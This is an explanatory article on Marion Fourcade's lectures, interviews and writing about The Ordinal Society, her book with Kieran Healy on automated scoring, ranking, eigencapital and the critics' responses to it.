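# Marion Fourcade's interviews and public talks on The Ordinal Society and AI

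## Who is Marion Fourcade, and where has she spoken about ranking and AI?

Marion Fourcade is a French sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, where she holds the Natalie Cohen chair and directs Social Science Matrix, the university's centre for research across the social sciences. She wrote *The Ordinal Society* with Kieran Healy, a sociologist at Duke University, and Harvard University Press published it in April 2024. *The Ordinal Society* examines what happens when organisations use computers to score and rank people in more and more areas of life. Fourcade has presented its argument to university audiences in the United States and Europe since shortly before it was published, and she has also written on generative AI.

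Fourcade's work on scoring grew out of an older question about how people decide what things are worth. Her first book, *Economists and Societies* (2009), compared the economics profession in the United States, Britain and France. It won the American Sociological Association's Distinguished Book Award and the Ludwik Fleck prize in science and technology studies, according to her biography in LSE's *The ordinal society* (2026), the London School of Economics' notice for one of her talks. Her 2011 article "Cents and Sensibility" examined the price of damaged nature. Talking About Organizations' *Economic Sociology & Valuation*, a podcast episode on that article, retells her comparison of two tanker spills, the Exxon Valdez in Alaska and the Amoco Cadiz off France, where the awards were out of proportion to the oil spilled. The explanation was partly legal, since American law has punitive damages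 and French law does not, and partly cultural, since Americans had come to treat wilderness as almost sacred and the French had no wilderness to treat that way.

She has also studied how the French and the Americans classify wine. Her studies share the idea that a price or a grade can look like a property of the object and still depend heavily on who does the grading and under what rules. In a French journal interview, *Entretien avec Marion Fourcade. « La classification, c’est de la morale ! »*, Bourgeron and Taillandier (2019) quote her as calling classification a matter of morals.

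*The Ordinal Society* extends this interest from oil and wine to people. Over about fifty years, computers moved from offices to homes to pockets, and organisations became able to record ordinary life in small standard units. The French review site La Vie des idées (2024) gives as examples exchanges on social networks, trips with Google Maps and purchases by bank card. Firms and states use automated methods to score people from such records, then use the scores to predict risk and allocate resources. Fourcade and Healy argue that this sorting now alters who gets which opportunities, how people experience status from day to day, how firms compete, and what everyone thinks people deserve. They define an ordinal society as one that allocates goods, opportunities and esteem through automated measurement and ranking. Their boldest claim is that people accept the resulting order as right because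 the methods look powerful, "even when the data is bad". People who score well find life convenient and feel that they have earned it, while people who score badly are treated more harshly and also blamed.

### What "ordinal" means

An ordinal number gives a place in a sequence, such as first, second or third. Suppose three people apply for one flat and a screening company scores them 720, 715 and 560. Ranking them first, second and third hides the fact that the top two are practically tied while the last is far behind. The first applicant gets the flat by a margin of five points, which may be less than the error in the score.

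Suppose the landlord's software also labels everyone under 600 "high risk". The third applicant now has a category as well as a position, and another company can feed that category into its own score. In *Categories All the Way Down*, Fourcade and Healy (2017) described how measurements produce categories of essential worth, and how categories that people take for natural become the basis of new measurements. After enough rounds, it is hard to tell where the process started. Fourcade's 2022 German book, which appears in the Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio*, names these operations in its title, *Zählen, benennen, ordnen* ("counting, naming, ordering").

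The word "ordinal" also alludes to *ordinateur*, the French word for computer, as Healy explained on *Mindscape*, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast. Healy said that IBM's French branch consulted Jacques Perret, a professor of Latin at the Sorbonne, when it was naming its new machine in the 1950s. Perret proposed *ordinateur*, an old word once used in theology for a God who brings order to the world. Healy and Fourcade intend "ordinal" to suggest both a ranked list and a device that imposes order.

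Healy also said that people have always ranked one another, and that the filing cabinet was a revolution in its day. In his account, organisations can now measure more finely and reach more parts of life. He added that someone has to name things before anyone can rank them, and that naming is less natural than it looks. In talks he illustrates this with an American and a French diagram of the cuts of beef, which divide the same cow differently. He admitted that detailed profiles of individuals are hard to put to use, and that even a retailer with decades of a customer's purchases may recommend the wrong things. His strongest example was the American credit score, a single number that any shop assistant can call up and that now matters well outside lending. The example is fair, and it suggests that the thesis is better supported for credit than for the average online shop.

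Healy was Carroll's only guest. Episode 278 came out on 10 June 2024, according to Metacast's podcast listing, *Kieran Healy on the Technology of Ranking People* (2024). The episode is good evidence for what the book's vocabulary means, but it is no evidence for how Fourcade presents it, since co-authors can stress different things when they talk about their book.

### Machine learning and language models

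In machine learning, programmers give software examples instead of a rule. For example, a lender might have records of a million past borrowers. The program adjusts the weight it gives to income, missed payments and other factors until its predictions fit what those borrowers did, and the lender then uses it to assess new applicants. The output is often a number, such as a probability of default, which makes applicants easy to rank.

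A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning system that developers train on large amounts of text, at first mostly by making it predict the next word or piece of a word. When a user enters a prompt, the model generates a text reply. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs.

The label "AI" covers programs that score people, programs that generate text, and much else. The linguist Emily Bender objects to the label for that reason. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) lists systems that predict the shape of proteins, play chess, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text, and denies that they form one coherent set of technologies. That goes rather far, because many of these systems now share neural-network methods, but distinguishing between their uses helps in reading Fourcade. A program that scores tenants affects people differently from one that drafts letters,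 and her lectures, to judge by their abstracts, are mostly about scoring. Her views on LLMs appear mainly in print, notably in an essay for *The Economist* with the political scientist Henry Farrell.

### The lectures before the book

Fourcade was giving versions of the argument almost six years before the book came out. On 7 May 2018 she spoke in Berlin, in a series that the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) ran with Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. The agency has a 69-minute video of the talk, *Social order in the digital society*, online. In the accompanying abstract, Fourcade (2018) raises a question about machine learning, without using the term, when she asks how anyone can justify techniques that get better at predicting outcomes while becoming harder for humans to understand.

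Two of HIIG's student staff also wrote an account of the evening, *Social order in the digital society* (2018). They report that she began with American credit agencies, which gathered information on merchants in the 1840s and on consumers from the 1870s. The industry concentrated in the 1970s and 1980s and computerised, which led to the modern credit score. By their account, she was already using two terms she had coined: *übercapital*, the advantage that a good digital record brings (she and Healy later renamed it eigencapital), and *lumpenscoretariat*, for people with very low scores or none. The account paraphrases her, so the video is the better source for her exact words.

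The next year she gave the annual lecture of the *British Journal of Sociology*, which was announced for 25 October under the title "Ordinal Citizenship" (LSE, 2019). She started from the twentieth-century welfare state, whose universal rights had softened the effects of economic inequality. In 2021 the journal published her article of the same title and, in the same issue, her four-page piece "The Unbearable Rightness of Being Ranked".

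On 16 September 2021, Fourcade spoke online with Jenna Burrell about "The Society of Algorithms", which they had just written together for the *Annual Review of Sociology*. Burrell, an information scientist, was then moving from Berkeley to the research institute Data & Society. The Platform Economies Research Network's *Conversation on "The Society of Algorithms"* (2021) links to a recording of the stream.

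The last of the early lectures is the closest to the finished book. Fourcade gave it in Hamburg on 27 June 2022, at a prize ceremony of the Hamburg Institute for Social Research, and it was released as a podcast episode. In the abstract, Fourcade (2022) follows algorithms into education, medicine, credit, insurance, criminal justice and the public sphere. She argues that they create new forms of capital in markets, change the conditions of citizenship in the state and, across society, promote inequality that people justify by measurement. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the lecture, so she had developed her framework before chatbots had a mass public, and she has had to fit whatever she has since said about generative AI to a theory she built for scores.

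Her interviews in other languages are also early. The 2019 interview is the latest one found in French, and her German interview, from 2013, is about a Franco-German research centre, not digital ranking.

### The lectures since early 2024

Fourcade's fullest and most concrete abstract dates from just before the book's publication, when she was due to speak in Harvard's sociology colloquium on 20 February 2024. Harvard University's *The Ordinal Society* (2024) prints it in the first person ("Kieran Healy and I show"), so the wording is presumably hers. She starts with Gmail and Instagram, free services whose users supply the raw material for predictions about their purchases and even their character. She observes that "nobody wants to ride with an unrated cab driver anymore" and asks what will hold people together while they obsess over order and difference. Columbia University's *Spring 2024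 Departmental Colloquium Series* (2024) records that she was also in Columbia's colloquium programme that term, while she was a visiting professor at Princeton.

The University of Edinburgh planned to host both authors on 1 July 2024 for a two-and-a-half-hour conversation, with the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and a group called The Platform Social as discussants. The organisers offered a livestream, but University of Edinburgh's *The Ordinal Society* (2024) gives no link to a recording. Its description is weak evidence of Fourcade's views because the organisers wrote it and included two endorsements of the book.

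By the following winter she had a new title, "Political Economy of the Ordinal Society", for a talk at Stanford on 27 February 2025. The emphasis had changed too. Stanford University's *Political Economy of the Ordinal Society* (2025) omits the taxi, the free email account and the question about what holds people together. Her list of effects now begins with a change in "the process of capital accumulation", followed by the spread of financial logic into everyday life, and then competition, moral judgment and inequality. The notice includes the abstract but no recording.

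She used the same title in Cologne on 15 May 2025, when she opened the fortieth-anniversary symposium of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies (MPIfG). This is the best documented of her talks since the book. MPIfG (2025) confirmed afterwards that she had spoken on how the use of algorithms promotes new forms of social organisation and inequality, whereas most of the other talks are documented only by an advance notice. The institute has also posted a video of the lecture, *Political Economy of the Ordinal Society* (Fourcade, 2025). It is the only recording to have surfaced of her lectures on the published book, and it has no transcript.

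In 2026 she returned to the plain title. Northwestern University's *Department of Sociology Colloquium* (2026) lists her talk for 30 April, in person and on Zoom. The LSE scheduled an in-person public event for 21 May, with the sociologist Rebecca Elliott as chair. The LSE notice has no recording, and its abstract is nearly identical to the Stanford one from fifteen months earlier. The Stanford abstract describes scores and metrics as a scaffolding "upon which social life depends", while the LSE abstract says they structure social life "down to its most intimate aspects". UC Davis' *Spring Lecture*, an undated notice from another campus of her own university, repeats the LSE version almost word for word.

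Fourcade does not use the terms "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "language model" in any of these abstracts, from Harvard to London. This is weak evidence of what she said in the talks, because speakers submit hundred-word abstracts months ahead and reuse them. She may well have talked about chatbots for half the hour, or taken questions on little else. But the abstracts do show that she continued to advertise the score as her subject through two years of very rapid change in AI.

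The exception is a panel at the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting. The programme lists Fourcade for a ninety-minute invited session on what sociology can add to debates about AI, alongside Karen Levy (who had endorsed the book), Mona Sloane, James Evans, Barbara Kiviat and Robb Willer. The organisers wanted to discuss how sociological ideas could inform the design, evaluation and governance of AI systems, and whether research with communities could make AI development more democratic. The programme entry is evidence that they invited her, but not that she took part, and it doesn't include her answers to these questions.

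## How does she say personal data becomes rank and profit?

The abstracts for Fourcade's Stanford and LSE talks attribute changes in capital accumulation and everyday finance to the "atomization of human experience" into data, but neither explains how it causes them. Part of the explanation is in the 2018 Berlin lecture, and the rest is in the book and in articles she wrote with Healy and with Daniel Kluttz, a colleague at Berkeley.

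A firm gives a service away, and people leave records when they use it. The firm keeps the records because organisations now believe they should. Models turn the records into scores, which firms use to decide prices, access and terms.

### A free service as a gift

In Berlin, according to the students' write-up, Fourcade called the exchange a Faustian bargain, in which people give up their souls, in the form of their privacy, for free services. In print she prefers to compare it to a gift. *A Maussian bargain*, her 2020 paper with Kluttz, draws on Marcel Mauss, the French anthropologist who argued that gifts came before markets and that a gift obliges the recipient to give something back. Unlike Faust, who knew what he had to give up, someone who accepts a gift has agreed to no terms and cannot tell when they have given back enough.

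Fourcade and Kluttz developed the idea from 23 interviews, mostly with people who build, study or regulate data businesses around San Francisco, and from more than 55 hours at industry and academic events. The co-founder of a contact-details service described a "give-to-get model", in which users look up other people's details for free but must share information of their own. On social media the return gift is harder to see, because users think they are sharing photographs with friends, not with Instagram. This vagueness benefits the firm, which can keep collecting data as long as the relationship lasts. It also hampers competition authorities, whose usual tests start from a price.

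A firm can also give others access to its users' data. In 2007 Facebook opened its network to outside developers and let them collect data on users and their friends. The developers' games and quizzes made the site more attractive. About 270,000 people installed one personality quiz, which collected data on as many as 87 million people because it also reached the installers' friends. Others then used the data for political marketing in what became the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In the book, Fourcade and Healy call the wider process, in which platforms extract value from the ordinary social interaction they host, the "exfiltration of sociality".

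Economists describe this exchange in less sinister terms. Brookings' *The partial data barter trades of the digital economy* argues that most firms pay for data through lower prices. The payment is the difference between the actual price and what the price would have been without the data, so a free app that would otherwise cost five dollars a month pays its user five dollars a month. This description works well for a supermarket loyalty card, where the shopper sees both prices, but less well for a social network with no paid version, because nobody observes the price without the data and the firm may find new uses for the data years later.

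In *The digitalizing process*, a contribution to a symposium on the book, the sociologist Chorev (2025) finds the book's account of privacy too forgiving of the industry, because people who trade privacy for participation often have misleading or incomplete information about what they are giving up. Fourcade and Kluttz's interviews cannot settle the matter, because they spoke to founders, engineers, lawyers and journalists, and did not ask a sample of ordinary users whether they felt that they owed anything.

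### The data imperative

In *Seeing like a market*, Fourcade and Healy (2017) use "data imperative" to mean the pressure on organisations to collect as much data as they can, often before they know how they will use it. Professionals recommend collecting data and competitors already do it, but Fourcade and Healy think the strongest pressure comes from technology, because firms collect data when they are able to. Managers assume that recorded phone calls will become valuable once software can analyse them. If a firm cannot extract the value itself, data brokers will offer to do it.

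The American state laid much of the groundwork. It introduced Social Security numbers during the New Deal solely to track the earnings of workers covered by the new programme. The tax authority began using them in the early 1960s, and from 1970 the law required banks to collect them. Lenders could then match a person's records across many institutions. The federal government also paid for much of the early internet.

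The data imperative explains why organisations collect data, but not whether they profit from it. Fourcade and Healy describe the collecting as partly ceremonial, done to make an organisation look modern. If they are right, much of the stored data may never make any money, and they grant in the same article that "big data may produce small insights". The claim about capital accumulation therefore depends on what firms manage to do with the data after collecting it.

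### From scores to prices

Credit is Fourcade and Healy's best example. In the early 1970s federal rules stopped American lenders from considering race, sex or marital status, so lenders turned to records of how each person borrowed and saved. Scores based on these records let them charge risky borrowers more instead of refusing them, and lending expanded enormously. By the 2010s employers and landlords were also consulting credit reports. Someone with a low score can lose a job or a flat because of it, fall behind on payments and end up with an even lower score.

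Fourcade and Healy call a position in such a system a "classification situation" if it affects a person's chances in life. Someone in a bad position can still be a good customer. Companies may pay a lot for lists of people with gambling problems, for example. Financial logic has entered everyday life most clearly in the way landlords and employers now assess people as lenders do, asking how much risk a person carries and on what terms that person is worth taking on.

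The book goes well beyond credit. Bonnamy explains in a 2025 review, *Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, The Ordinal Society*, that someone who buys a phone owns the device, but the seller controls the data it keeps producing and can build further services on them. Fourcade and Healy also describe "layered financialization", in which data support new speculative products while technology firms themselves depend on investors. In *Every Relevant Detail*, the legal scholar Viljoen doubts that speculative fads such as meme stocks have much to do with ranking. Viljoen also observes that Tesla can use driving data to improve its cars or to set one driver's insurance premium, and that only some such uses depend on the driver's standing. This is a good objection because a firm can get rich from data without ranking anybody, a distinction that Fourcade's abstracts don't make.

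Insurance is a harder case for the book than it first appears. The sociologist Greta Krippner, in the same symposium as Chorev, points out that insurers still set prices largely by gender, marital status and age, even though they advertise dashboard trackers. In *Keeping score*, their reply to the symposium, Fourcade and Healy answer that the law lets insurers keep these categories, that the industry is catching up fast, and that priced categories and individual scores are two forms of the same thing. The last point is arithmetically correct, because if being under 25 adds 300 dollars to a premium and being unmarried adds 50, the total is already a kind of score. But Krippner was asking whether insurers price people by their individual behaviour, and the book overstates how far the industry has moved in that direction.

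### Eigencapital and the lumpenscoretariat

In Berlin, Fourcade used the word "übercapital" for the advantage people gain from such scores. The word alludes to Uber and to the German for "above". The concept extends the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that education, manners and contacts are forms of capital because, like money, they bring advantages. The students describe übercapital as an overall evaluation of a person's digital traces, which that person can neither see nor control.

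The word that replaced it, "eigencapital", is older than the lecture. Fourcade and Healy proposed it as an equally good name in *Seeing like a market*, which went online in December 2016, and settled on it in the book. People with a lot of eigencapital get better prices, better service and kinder treatment.

"Eigen" comes from linear algebra. Suppose an analyst records everyone's connections in a table A, with 1 for a connection and 0 for none, and wants each person's score to be proportional to the sum of their contacts' scores. The list of scores, v, must then satisfy Av = λv for some constant λ, so v is an eigenvector of A. Two people with one contact each can get different scores if one of those contacts is much better connected.

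The mathematics suggests that everyone has a single number, and Chorev reads the book that way, which raises the question of why a credit card company and a university would want to rely on the same metric. In *Keeping score*, Fourcade and Healy deny that they ever assumed a single metric. They compare a credit score to a diploma, which is part of someone's cultural capital but a poor summary of it, and redefine eigencapital as a data-driven profile of a person's standing on the measures that institutions care about. This makes the idea more plausible but harder to test, because a profile that each institution reads differently gives a researcher no obvious quantity to measure. Bonnamy, however, admires eigencapital because it is quantitative by design, unlike Bourdieu's symbolic capital. In 2017 Fourcade and Healy wrote that this capital existed "mainly in potentia", and their reply doesn't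 show that it has since become a measurable whole.

The lumpenscoretariat, the people with very low scores or none, is at the other end. The name plays on Marx's *lumpenproletariat*, the underclass beneath the working class. In *Seeing like a market*, Fourcade and Healy apply it mainly to people who are too poor to interest even predatory lenders and who live mostly on cash. They add that better-off people can also briefly come under suspicion. The payment system at a petrol station in a poor part of Oakland refused a card belonging to one of them, evidently Fourcade. The clerk blamed the neighbourhood, and the card worked a few minutes later in Berkeley.

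### The scientist who paid in cash

To show what happens to people who leave no records, Fourcade told her Berlin audience about an American scientist who tried to hide her pregnancy by paying only in cash. According to the write-up, the scientist "became a target of the authorities" after trying to buy a $500 Amazon voucher. Americans associate cash with low incomes and therefore with crime, so people who leave no records look untrustworthy.

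The scientist was Janet Vertesi, a sociologist of technology, and her own account is milder. *My Experiment Opting Out of Big Data* (Vertesi, 2014) describes nine months of browsing through Tor, which disguises where a user's traffic comes from, and buying everything from vitamins to maternity clothes with cash. She asked relatives to keep her pregnancy offline and unfriended an uncle who congratulated her in a Facebook message. When her husband went to a corner shop to buy enough gift cards for a pushchair, a sign behind the cashier warned that the shop could limit purchases of prepaid cards and had to report excessive ones to the authorities.

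Vertesi doesn't say that anyone reported the couple or that the authorities did anything. The figure of 500 dollars comes from Fourcade and Healy. Their 2017 version correctly says that the husband was the buyer, and it also mentions no action by the authorities. Fourcade had co-written that version well before she spoke in Berlin, so the students may have introduced the exaggeration. The video of the lecture should show whether they did.

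The episode does show that hiding from advertisers takes enormous effort and can end up looking like money laundering. Marketers had a strong motive to find her. Vertesi cites a *Financial Times* report that the news of one pregnancy was as valuable to them as basic demographic details on up to 200 people. But the sign applied to every customer, so it is not an example of scoring. Nobody looked Vertesi up, found an empty file and turned her away. She was also withdrawing the cash from somewhere, so she was still in the records and had hidden only one fact about herself. One middle-class couple's experience is also not enough to establish how often shops or banks treat people without records as suspects, or how much of that suspicion is about poverty. Researchers would have to compare people on similar incomes with and without credit files to find out.

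### How the account differs from Zuboff's

The best-known rival account is Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff argues that firms record more of what people do online than they need to run their services, turn this "behavioral surplus" into predictions, and sell the predictions to advertisers. Fourcade and Healy accept much of this. The legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba, reviewing their book for Jotwell in 2026, uses Zuboff's term to explain their point that users generate new data rather than merely handing over existing facts.

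Zuboff describes firms' collection of data as incursions into undefended territory, but Fourcade and Kluttz think this fits badly with the experience of accepting a friend's invitation or a free email account. Their Facebook example supports both views. The 270,000 people who installed the quiz had accepted a gift, but most of the 87 million people whose data was collected had never used the quiz, and "taking" seems the better word for what happened to them.

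Fourcade and Healy also put more weight on relationships than Zuboff does. Bonnamy notes that they write of a "social substrate" rather than a behavioural surplus. In *Keeping score* they contrast a security camera, which only watches people from outside, with a platform, which is also where people meet. They also worry more about hierarchy than control, an emphasis that Viljoen thinks is exactly right. A tenant-screening score can do harm without changing anyone's behaviour, because it helps decide who gets the flat. But on how data acquire their value, Viljoen prefers the work of another legal scholar, Julie Cohen, who pays closer attention to the legal choices involved.

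### Is it a theory of the West?

Most of these examples are American, and Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra, the symposium's third critic, asks where the ordinal society exists. He says that people in Mexico and Brazil use Facebook more per head than Americans do, and that credit scores matter in both countries. But he finds no direct equivalent there of Credit Karma, which helps people track their credit, and he thinks attitudes to personal data are notably different.

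Fourcade and Healy agree that countries vary, and reply that their two main cases, the United States and China, are politically very different. They concede that targeted advertising is probably less pervasive in poorer countries, but they see ranking spreading there in other ways, such as through politics and new systems for delivering state benefits. Including China does answer the charge that the theory covers only the West, but it gives little insight into Mexico or Brazil. Their description of China has also become more careful. The Berlin write-up mentions experiments with a "social score" that would combine many databases, while the 2025 reply refers to multiple scoring systems.

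Migozzi (2025), in *From the subprime to the premium, from California to fascism?*, calls the objection to the book's Western focus justified, but also gives some of the best evidence against it. He began fieldwork on housing in South Africa in 2015, expecting to study prices, but everyone from township estate agents to bankers kept bringing up credit scores. Bad scores were preventing people from getting mortgages in a country where apartheid law had long restricted who could own a home. Fourcade and Healy (2025), in *Tales of light and darkness*, respond to Migozzi's review without addressing the Western focus. They do adopt his point about "premiums", which is that platforms sell subscription tiers that improve users' visibility and position.

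India fits Fourcade's argument less well. Chorev cites Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, which let previously undocumented citizens receive welfare benefits. That is consistent with Fourcade's view that being missing from the records puts people at a disadvantage. But these citizens gained an identity number, which doesn't rank them.

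## Why does she think people accept being ranked, and can they resist?

Fourcade argues that people with bad scores get a bad reputation as well as a higher price. By contrast, the owner of a house on a flood plain pays more for insurance without anyone thinking less of them. She ends her Stanford and LSE abstracts by claiming that scoring has sustained "insidious forms of social competition, moral judgment, and inequality". In the earlier Harvard abstract, Fourcade and Healy explain the link between price and reputation by saying that old social advantages turn into "measures of merit". They also warn that people like these systems too much to give them up easily.

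### How a score comes to look deserved

In *Ordinal citizenship*, the printed version of her lecture for the *British Journal of Sociology*, Fourcade (2021) argues that scores have moral force because they brought a real gain in equality. Racial minorities and feminist organisations had fought hard for access to credit, and anyone who had met a prejudiced loan officer had good reason to prefer a score that promised to judge all applicants by their own behaviour.

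Once everyone can apply on the same terms, people who do badly seem to have only themselves to blame. Fourcade takes this idea from two British sociologists who wrote about education. T. H. Marshall observed in 1950 that equal opportunity amounts to "the equal right to be recognised as unequal". Michael Young, who coined the word "meritocracy" in a 1958 satire, predicted that the winners would hoard resources and tell the losers that their failure was their own fault.

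But behaviour depends on circumstances. Suppose two tenants lose their jobs in the same month. One borrows the rent from her parents, and the other pays three weeks late. A screening company's file will show one reliable tenant and one unreliable one, with nothing about the parents. Over millions of files, scores that ignore race and class can in this way reproduce the differences between races and classes. In *Every Relevant Detail*, Viljoen concludes that officials who mistake such differences for bad habits will teach better behaviour without addressing the cause. Fourcade's lecture gives the example of personal finance programmes, which teach children how to build "good credit". By February 2020, 45 American states had put personal finance into their school curriculum standards.

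In the last step, people come to treat a place on a list as a judgment of worth. Fourcade holds that any queue or ranking implies a view about who ought to come first, and that debt has long made some people feel ashamed and others superior. She cites experiments by Accominotti and Tadmon (2020) in which treating merit as something measured tended to strengthen people's belief that they and others deserve their social positions. Migozzi gives a cruder example from a 2024 podcast, in which Joe Rogan told Elon Musk that to reach the top of a popular video game "you have to be exceptional, period, as a human being". Musk agreed, and added that he had been one of the world's best Quake players.

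Yet firms design many scores to find customers and workers who will make them money, not to measure merit. Someone who never uses a credit card may have a low credit score, however careful they are with money. TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, favours workers who complete more tasks, so doing each task well is not enough. Uber warns passengers who never rate their drivers that their own rating may fall. A firm can also change its rules, and then people move up or down without having done anything.

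Fourcade also holds that scoring methods have become too complicated for people to understand. This creates a difficulty for her argument, because it would be odd for people to feel they had earned a result under rules they don't know. Viljoen observes that people who rank badly often do find the system arbitrary. Social media users, for example, complain of "shadowbanning" when they suspect a platform of secretly hiding their posts. People with good scores probably accept the system most readily, while many of the others may be resigned to their scores without agreeing with them. Finding out how many blame themselves would require asking them.

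### Convenience for some, blame for others

To people with good scores, convenience seems to confirm that the ranking is right. Viljoen describes the "seamless rightness" of a car pulling up just when someone needs it. The book's model case is TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for ranking Xbox players. It puts the best players on a leaderboard and matches everyone with opponents of similar ability, so most people get a good game. Fourcade and Healy think organisations are now using such methods in ordinary life. Losing matters more there than in a game, where a player can start again, because a rejected tenant still needs somewhere to live.

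Migozzi's point about premiums implies that people now seek out a good rank. "Subprime" borrowers pay extra in interest and "premium" members pay extra in fees, but only the members see the cost as a choice and a mark of distinction. Selling rank is risky for the seller, though. As Viljoen points out, a dating app that lets people pay for a better position undermines its own claim to rank them fairly.

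People at the other end are often reproached as well as penalized. In her lecture, Fourcade mentions Australian welfare recipients, who get "demerit points" if they miss required activities and can then lose their payments. They can hardly opt out, because they need the money. In *Keeping score*, Fourcade and Healy contrast this scrutiny with the kind privileged people face. In spring 2025, eight leading American colleges announced that they would look for evidence of civility in applicants' online debates, which other students score. An applicant who scores badly can still apply to other colleges.

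### How far does ranking reach?

*Ordinal Exchanges*, a November 2025 post on Healy's website, lists seven scholars who discussed the book in two journal symposia. The three in the *Socio-Economic Review* mostly asked whether ranking is as dominant as the title suggests. Krippner finds the argument "somewhat totalizing", as if scores had replaced every other way of organising social life. She would treat ranking as one process among several and "unbundling" as the most important. In unbundling, digital technology breaks products, jobs and identities into small pieces, which people can put back together differently. Online, for instance, some have taken apart the old gender categories and made new ones. Krippner also notes that the historian Daniel Rodgers described a similar fragmentation of American society without mentioning digital technology.

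Fourcade and Healy reply that they never thought ranking had replaced everything else, only that measurement has become the first and most legitimate choice when organisations, and often individuals, make decisions. They accept that new classifications can liberate people, but they also point to the immigrant whom an algorithm labels a security risk because of social media posts. They say the outcome depends on how people design the system and what they want from it. That is a large concession, because if the purpose matters so much, ranking as such need not be oppressive. But they insist that hierarchy is built in, because these systems "include as a prelude to stacking". They don't respond to the point about Rodgers, which suggests that some of the individualism they connect with scoring predates it.

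Chorev sees a tension between the claim that the ordinal society is new and the complaint that it repeats old inequalities. Fourcade had already answered this in her lecture, where she said that both are partly true. Chorev's objection about solidarity is harder to answer. The book describes people splitting into ever narrower identities and not welcoming outsiders to speak. Chorev replies that Black Lives Matter started from the experiences of African Americans and welcomed everyone else, and that Jewish activists have joined the Palestinian solidarity movement. *Keeping score* doesn't address these cases. Neither movement was mainly a protest against scoring, but both are good evidence that people who live with constant ranking can still act together.

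### Why resistance is hard

The book ends with competition dissolving public goods and a warning that life in the ordinal society "may well be unbearable". Sauder (2025), a sociologist who reviewed it for *Administrative Science Quarterly*, compares this ending to Max Weber's iron cage and wishes he could find a flaw in it. Some reviewers in the *Journal of Cultural Economy* wanted a way out. In Fourcade and Healy's summary, Michelle Jackson offers a choice between reform, in which people use the technology to manage their own weaknesses, and revolt, in which they change who controls data and algorithms and share out the profits. Hatim Rahman, who has studied how algorithms control workers on job platforms, wants to hear more about how individuals and marginalised groups could use ranking tools for their own ends.

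Fourcade and Healy give two reasons for doubting that collective resistance will come easily. The first is that people find these systems irresistible when they use them. Nobody had to force free email or social networks on them. The web's design also lets people run small independent sites, but most prefer a service that does the work for them. A study of taxis in Buenos Aires by the third reviewer, Juan del Nido, shows the political consequence, which is that a government that bans Uber takes away something many drivers and passengers want.

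People also accept being ranked because the systems shape their behaviour directly, without having to persuade them. Fourcade and Healy draw on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who distinguished discipline from control. A school or a prison disciplines people until they follow its rules of their own accord, while control adjusts what people can easily do. An Uber passenger with a poor rating, for instance, might wait longer for a car and never learn why. The passenger has no order to disobey and no official to argue with. Viljoen retells a gentler case from the book. When Facebook added its "Like" button in 2009, users got a quick way to congratulate a friend and the company got something it could count, and users then asked for more buttons.

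This second reason fits awkwardly with the argument about merit. If the systems work without persuasion, it matters less whether people think they deserve their scores, and showing them that the scores are unfair would not be enough to free them. The two ideas can both be true if people first use a service because it is convenient and later come to think its rankings are right. In that case, campaigners against unfair scores also have to offer people something just as easy to use.

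Fourcade and Healy argue that the number of ranking systems is another obstacle to resistance. They agree with Rahman that people often contest particular scores and sometimes get rid of them. Collective resistance is harder to imagine, because each person is busy improving their own position in many rankings at once. Fourcade's lecture adds that the groups scoring creates are statistical and keep changing. Borrowers whom a lender puts in the same risk band, for example, have probably never met.

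People also mobilise to protect rankings. In the lecture, Fourcade recalls that the College Board, which runs the SAT, an American university entrance test, proposed adding points for adversity and withdrew the plan soon after an outcry. A 2019 proposal to scrap the entrance exam for New York City's elite high schools failed in the legislature, although many people thought the exam produced racially unfair results. In both cases, a familiar test score seemed more objective than any correction to it.

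### "Self-organization men"

A few people can change the rules of the rankings they appear in. Fourcade and Healy call them "self-organization men", presumably a play on the "organization man", the conformist company employee of the 1950s. They are typically very rich, and Fourcade and Healy describe them funding election campaigns, lobbying or capturing governments, and buying media companies to stay at the top. Musk fits the description well. Viljoen cites the book's story that he was unhappy with how little attention his posts got on Twitter, which he owned, and worked with its engineers to make the algorithm promote them.

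Migozzi, writing in January 2025, asked whether the American version of the ordinal society was a breeding ground for fascism. He compared it with the historian Robert Paxton's definition of fascism, which includes an obsession with decline and victimhood and a mass party that abandons democratic liberties. In the book's conclusion, Fourcade and Healy write of a "will to progress" and a "will to power". Migozzi proposed adding a "will to follow", the comfort and pride people take in tagging along behind someone successful. Fourcade and Healy thought he was asking the right question. They replied that technology can now mobilise "armies of followers" behind a leader on a scale with few historical equivalents, and that the future might be darker than they had imagined a year earlier.

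The resemblance is worrying, but it can't show that ranking is the cause, since fascist movements first came to power without digital scores. The reply also complicates their account of resistance, because if platforms can gather millions of people behind a leader, they don't prevent collective action in general. Fourcade and Healy would have to show that the same platforms make it harder for people to organise as equals, and Chorev's examples count against that.

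### Law, unions and public provision

In her lecture, Fourcade acknowledges legal challenges to scoring and organised resistance to it, especially at work. *Keeping score* contains a better argument for law than its authors seem to notice. If insurance law has slowed the move to behavioural scores, as they told Krippner, then law can hold back scoring across a whole industry, even if the older pricing it protects is no fairer. Chorev thinks the path from sharing data to ranking people would have looked less inevitable with more attention to regulation and how it differs between jurisdictions. Fourcade and Healy say only that governments have had limited success in curbing technology companies through antitrust or regulation.

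Neither of their replies discusses trade unions. This is a gap, because the number of ranking systems is less of an obstacle to resistance at work than elsewhere. Drivers for one platform face the same company, rating system and pay formula, so they have a common opponent that scattered borrowers lack.

Fourcade and Healy are pessimistic about public provision at present, but not about what is possible. When Pardo-Guerra asked whether the ordinal society was inevitable, they said that it was not, and that things "could have been different and might be again". They date the decisive turn to when advertising became the web's main source of revenue. They think American policymakers now find a public search engine or a public LLM inconceivable, even though public money supported the early internet.

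Viljoen puts more faith in government, as perhaps the only institution big enough to stand up to the technology companies. A government captured by self-organization men would be little help, but that is a reason to defend public institutions, and Viljoen worries that careless criticism of ranking will turn readers against those institutions. Viljoen also complains that Fourcade and Healy never say in the book whether the trouble is the hierarchy itself or the way computers calculate it. Fourcade and Healy told their reviewers that they had set aside moral indignation and detailed policy to study how algorithms produce ideas about who deserves what. That is a reasonable choice for sociologists, but it offers little guidance to a legislature choosing between banning tenant scores and providing more public housing.

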